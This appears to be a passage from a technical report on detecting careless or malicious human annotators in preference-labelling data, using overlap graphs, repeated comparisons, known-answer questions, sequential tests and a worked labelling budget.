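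A modest number of random second labels is enough to connect all the annotators. If 100 annotators share 1,000 doubly labelled comparisons, each one shares about 20 comparisons, with about 18 different partners, and the graph contains about 1,000 triangles. This makes an isolated group or a graph without odd cycles extremely unlikely. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler also prove that, in their model of numerical estimates, the error depends on how well connected the assignment graph is, and large random graphs are almost as well connected as possible for their number of links.

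Random assignment still leaves some people with too little overlap if workloads vary. Giving 10% of comparisons a second label checks about two labels from someone who gave 20 and about 100 from someone who gave 1,000, but the test for a full inverter needs 72 overlaps in both cases. A minimum number of overlaps per annotator is therefore better than a percentage of comparisons. For someone with 100 labels, the collector could send 36 of their comparisons to other people and give that person 36 comparisons that others have labelled.

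Putting more labels on fewer comparisons makes each extra label more informative about the annotators. In the running example, catching a full inverter takes about 36 extra labels per annotator if each checked comparison has two labels in total, 30 if it has three and 24 if it has five. If all 100 annotators label the same comparisons, it takes only about 15, because the majority answer is almost certainly correct and each annotator can be checked against it.

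That design is attractive when the pool is mostly honest and has no expert, but it uses 1,500 labels on only 15 comparisons. It also builds any bias shared by most annotators into the answer key. Random pairs cover many more topics, which matters if a saboteur inverts labels on only one of them.

### Asking the same person twice

Repeating a comparison to the same annotator needs neither an expert nor a colleague. In the model of Liu, Wang and colleagues, the two answers match with probability

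½ + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ measures how inconsistent people are even when they are careful. If careful annotators repeat their answer 90% of the time, the usual test needs about 20 repeats to catch a guesser, and if they repeat it 80% of the time, about 45. Both figures are lower than the 63 ordinary known-answer questions the same test requires, because honest people with unusual tastes can still agree with themselves.

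Repeats still can't expose a full inverter, because η has no value that describes malice. The one-coin model leads to the same conclusion. If a person made fresh, independent errors each time, their two answers would match with probability (1 + θ²)/2, which is the same for θ = 0.5 and θ = −0.5. (Such a repeat would link the annotator to themselves in the overlap graph, making an odd cycle of length one that reveals the size of θ but not its sign. In practice, people tend to repeat their mistakes, so this would overstate how accurate they are.)

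Repeating comparisons exposes an annotator who inverts only some labels if they choose those labels at random. Suppose an annotator who would otherwise give the same answer 90% of the time when shown a comparison twice inverts a random 30% of their labels. Their two answers will match only 56% of the time. If a trigger phrase in the comparison makes them invert it both times, their rate of matching answers will look normal.

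When annotators answer a repeated comparison inconsistently on a value-laden prompt, the cause may be what Ghafouri and colleagues call "non-attitudes" rather than carelessness, so it seems fairer to repeat comparisons where one response is clearly better.

### Checking suspicious annotators more

If everyone gets the same number of checks, most of the checks go to people who are obviously honest. A sequential test avoids this. With ordinary known-answer questions, the collector can flag someone once wrong answers outnumber right ones by seven, and clear them once right answers outnumber wrong ones by three. In the running example, this rule flags 0.04% of honest annotators and 96% of full inverters. It takes about 6 questions on average to clear an honest annotator and 13 to decide about an inverter. Testing a pool of 99 honest annotators and one inverter takes about 600 questions, compared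 with 1,900 if everyone answers 19.

An expert grading a suspect's existing labels learns more from a random sample than from the labels colleagues disputed. In a random sample, an honest annotator is right 75% of the time and an inverter 25%. When a colleague as accurate as the honest annotator disagrees with them, those figures fall to 50% and 10%. The gap is narrower, so the expert would have to grade about one and a half times as many disputed labels to get the same evidence.

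An annotator who passes early tests may become careless later. Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers*, built a system that decides after each answer whether to give a worker a test question, assign real work or dismiss them. It models workers as skilled or unskilled, and assumes that either kind may start guessing. In simulations, it tested new workers several times, then made about one in every six questions a test, and added more tests after a wrong answer. Requesters on crowdsourcing sites usually set a fixed share of test questions, between 10% and 30%.

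They replayed answers from three sets of real workers who had matched phrases to Wikipedia entries. On one set, the adaptive policy collected 2,656 labels with 90.8% accuracy, while testing everyone seven times at the start gave 2,895 labels with 87.5% accuracy. When wrong labels were penalized heavily, the adaptive policy scored 111% higher. The advantage was smaller on a second set, where most poor workers left early without being dismissed. On the third, every policy lost points because few workers reached the target accuracy. The model doesn't include workers who do worse than guessing, so these results are more relevant to quality control than to sabotage.

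Karger and colleagues prove a limit on adaptive assignment that relies on workers coming and going, so a collector who learns that someone is excellent can't give that person more work. Under this assumption, to reduce the share of mislabelled comparisons to ε, the number of labels per comparison must grow in proportion to (1/q) ln(1/ε) for the worst pool of quality q, whether or not the collector adapts.

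Adapting assignments to earlier answers can still help with some pools of annotators. If some annotators are perfect and the rest guess, the collector can give the same block of 100 comparisons to one new person after another until two of them agree on every answer, which two guessers would almost never do. This scheme beats every fixed assignment on large datasets, but it fails if nobody is perfect.

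The limit applies to recovering labels from strangers, so it shouldn't discourage a company with contracted annotators from checking suspects more closely. Karger and colleagues conclude that tracking workers' reputations is essential to get the full benefit of adaptive assignment.

In Khetan and Oh's analysis, the gain from adaptive assignment depends on how much comparisons differ in difficulty. They measure how clear a comparison is by λ_i, which is 1 if perfect annotators would always agree and 0 if they would split evenly. A fixed assignment needs a budget proportional to 1/λ_min, where λ_min is the lowest λ_i, while an adaptive one needs a budget proportional to only 1/λ, where λ is the harmonic mean of the λ_i. If half the comparisons have λ_i = 1 and half have λ_i = 0.25, then λ is 0.4, and the fixed assignment needs 1.6 times the budget. Their adaptive method works in rounds, giving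 every comparison a few labels, settling those with a confident result and sending the rest to more people.

This puts the extra labels on the hardest comparisons, where labels reveal least about the annotators. A collector who wants to both improve the labels and find malicious annotators should probably set aside separate extra labels for each goal.

### When honest annotators may be a minority

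A few labels from someone the collector trusts can replace the assumption that honest annotators outweigh malicious ones. Suppose peer agreement has divided a pool into two opposing camps, and a trusted person grades 19 labels from one of them. If honest annotators are right 75% of the time and the malicious camp inverts its labels, checking whether most of the 19 are correct will identify the honest camp more than 99% of the time. The whole pool needs only these 19 graded labels, although any group that shares no comparisons with the rest needs its own.

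Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, prove a much more general result. Only a fraction α of the raters has to be reliable, and the others may collude and know how the reliable ones behave. The collector rates a few random items and wants to find a set of items almost as good as the true best fraction β of all items.

The collector's own ratings are necessary when α is below one half, because attackers could copy the reliable raters' behaviour exactly but apply it to a shuffled list of items. The two groups would then be equally consistent, and the collector could tell them apart only with outside evidence.

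Their method depends on reliable raters roughly agreeing about which items are best, so they form a cluster containing at least a fraction α of the pool. At most 1/α separate clusters can be that large, and the collector only has to find the one that matches the trusted ratings. With sparse data, two raters usually share no items, so the algorithm can't compare them directly. Instead, it fills in a table of each rater's likely top items, with a constraint that favours tables in which many rows are alike. It then scores the rows against the trusted ratings and averages the best ones.

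To come within ε of the best possible average quality, the collector has to rate on the order of ln(1/(αβε))/(βε²) items, a number that doesn't grow with the pool. Each rater must give on the order of (m/n)/(βα³ε⁴) ratings, where m is the number of items and n the number of raters. Preference data fit this framework if we treat "response A is better" as an item's quality. For 10,000 comparisons and 100 annotators, with α = 0.4, β = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and the unstated constants set to 1, the collector would rate about 780 comparisons, which is feasible. But each annotator would have to give about 31 million ratings, when there are only 10,000 comparisons to rate. The theorem shows that trusted ratings can replace an honest majority, but it doesn't help decide how many labels to buy. It also guarantees only a good list of items, so it may not identify which raters are malicious.

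### A worked budget

Suppose 100 annotators have each labelled 100 of 10,000 comparisons, and the collector can collect 2,000 more labels, or 20 per annotator. Nearly all the annotators are honest and label 75% of ordinary comparisons correctly. The table shows the chance of flagging a malicious annotator or a spammer at a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% or less.

| Use of the 2,000 labels | Always inverts | Spammer | Inverts a random 30% |
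| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random second labels (40 overlaps each) | 57% | 8% | 2% |
| Everyone labels the same 20 comparisons | 96% | 25% | 6% |
| 20 ordinary known-answer questions each | 96% | 25% | 6% |
| 20 clear known-answer questions each | Over 99.9% | 98% | 66% |
| 20 repeated comparisons each | Under 0.1% | 87% | 71% |

(The last row assumes that honest annotators repeat their answers 90% of the time. The 71% falls to almost nothing if the annotator inverts the same comparisons both times.)

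Clear questions with known answers are the best single use of extra labels, and a sequential test reduces the number needed. If the collector designs the test to catch someone who inverts 30% of labels, it clears an honest annotator after about 11 questions on average and flags one who inverts every label after about four. Testing the whole pool takes roughly 1,100 questions. With 99 honest annotators and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per annotator, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one of them is about 9%.

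The collector could spend 700 of the remaining 900 labels on random second labels. Each annotator would then have 14 overlaps, which is too few to judge anyone individually, but the collector could combine them to estimate the pool's average accuracy with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. That would show whether the assumed 75% is realistic. If expert labels cost no more than ordinary ones, a trusted expert could use the last 200 to grade all the existing labels of two flagged annotators. This would show whether those two also do badly on real work, and perhaps on which topics.

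An annotator's performance on clear questions may not predict their performance on ordinary comparisons, where each person has given few labels. Even if an expert graded all 100 labels from someone who inverts 30% of them, the test would flag that person only about 54% of the time. If 50 people had split the same work, each would have given 200 labels, more than the 172 the test requires.
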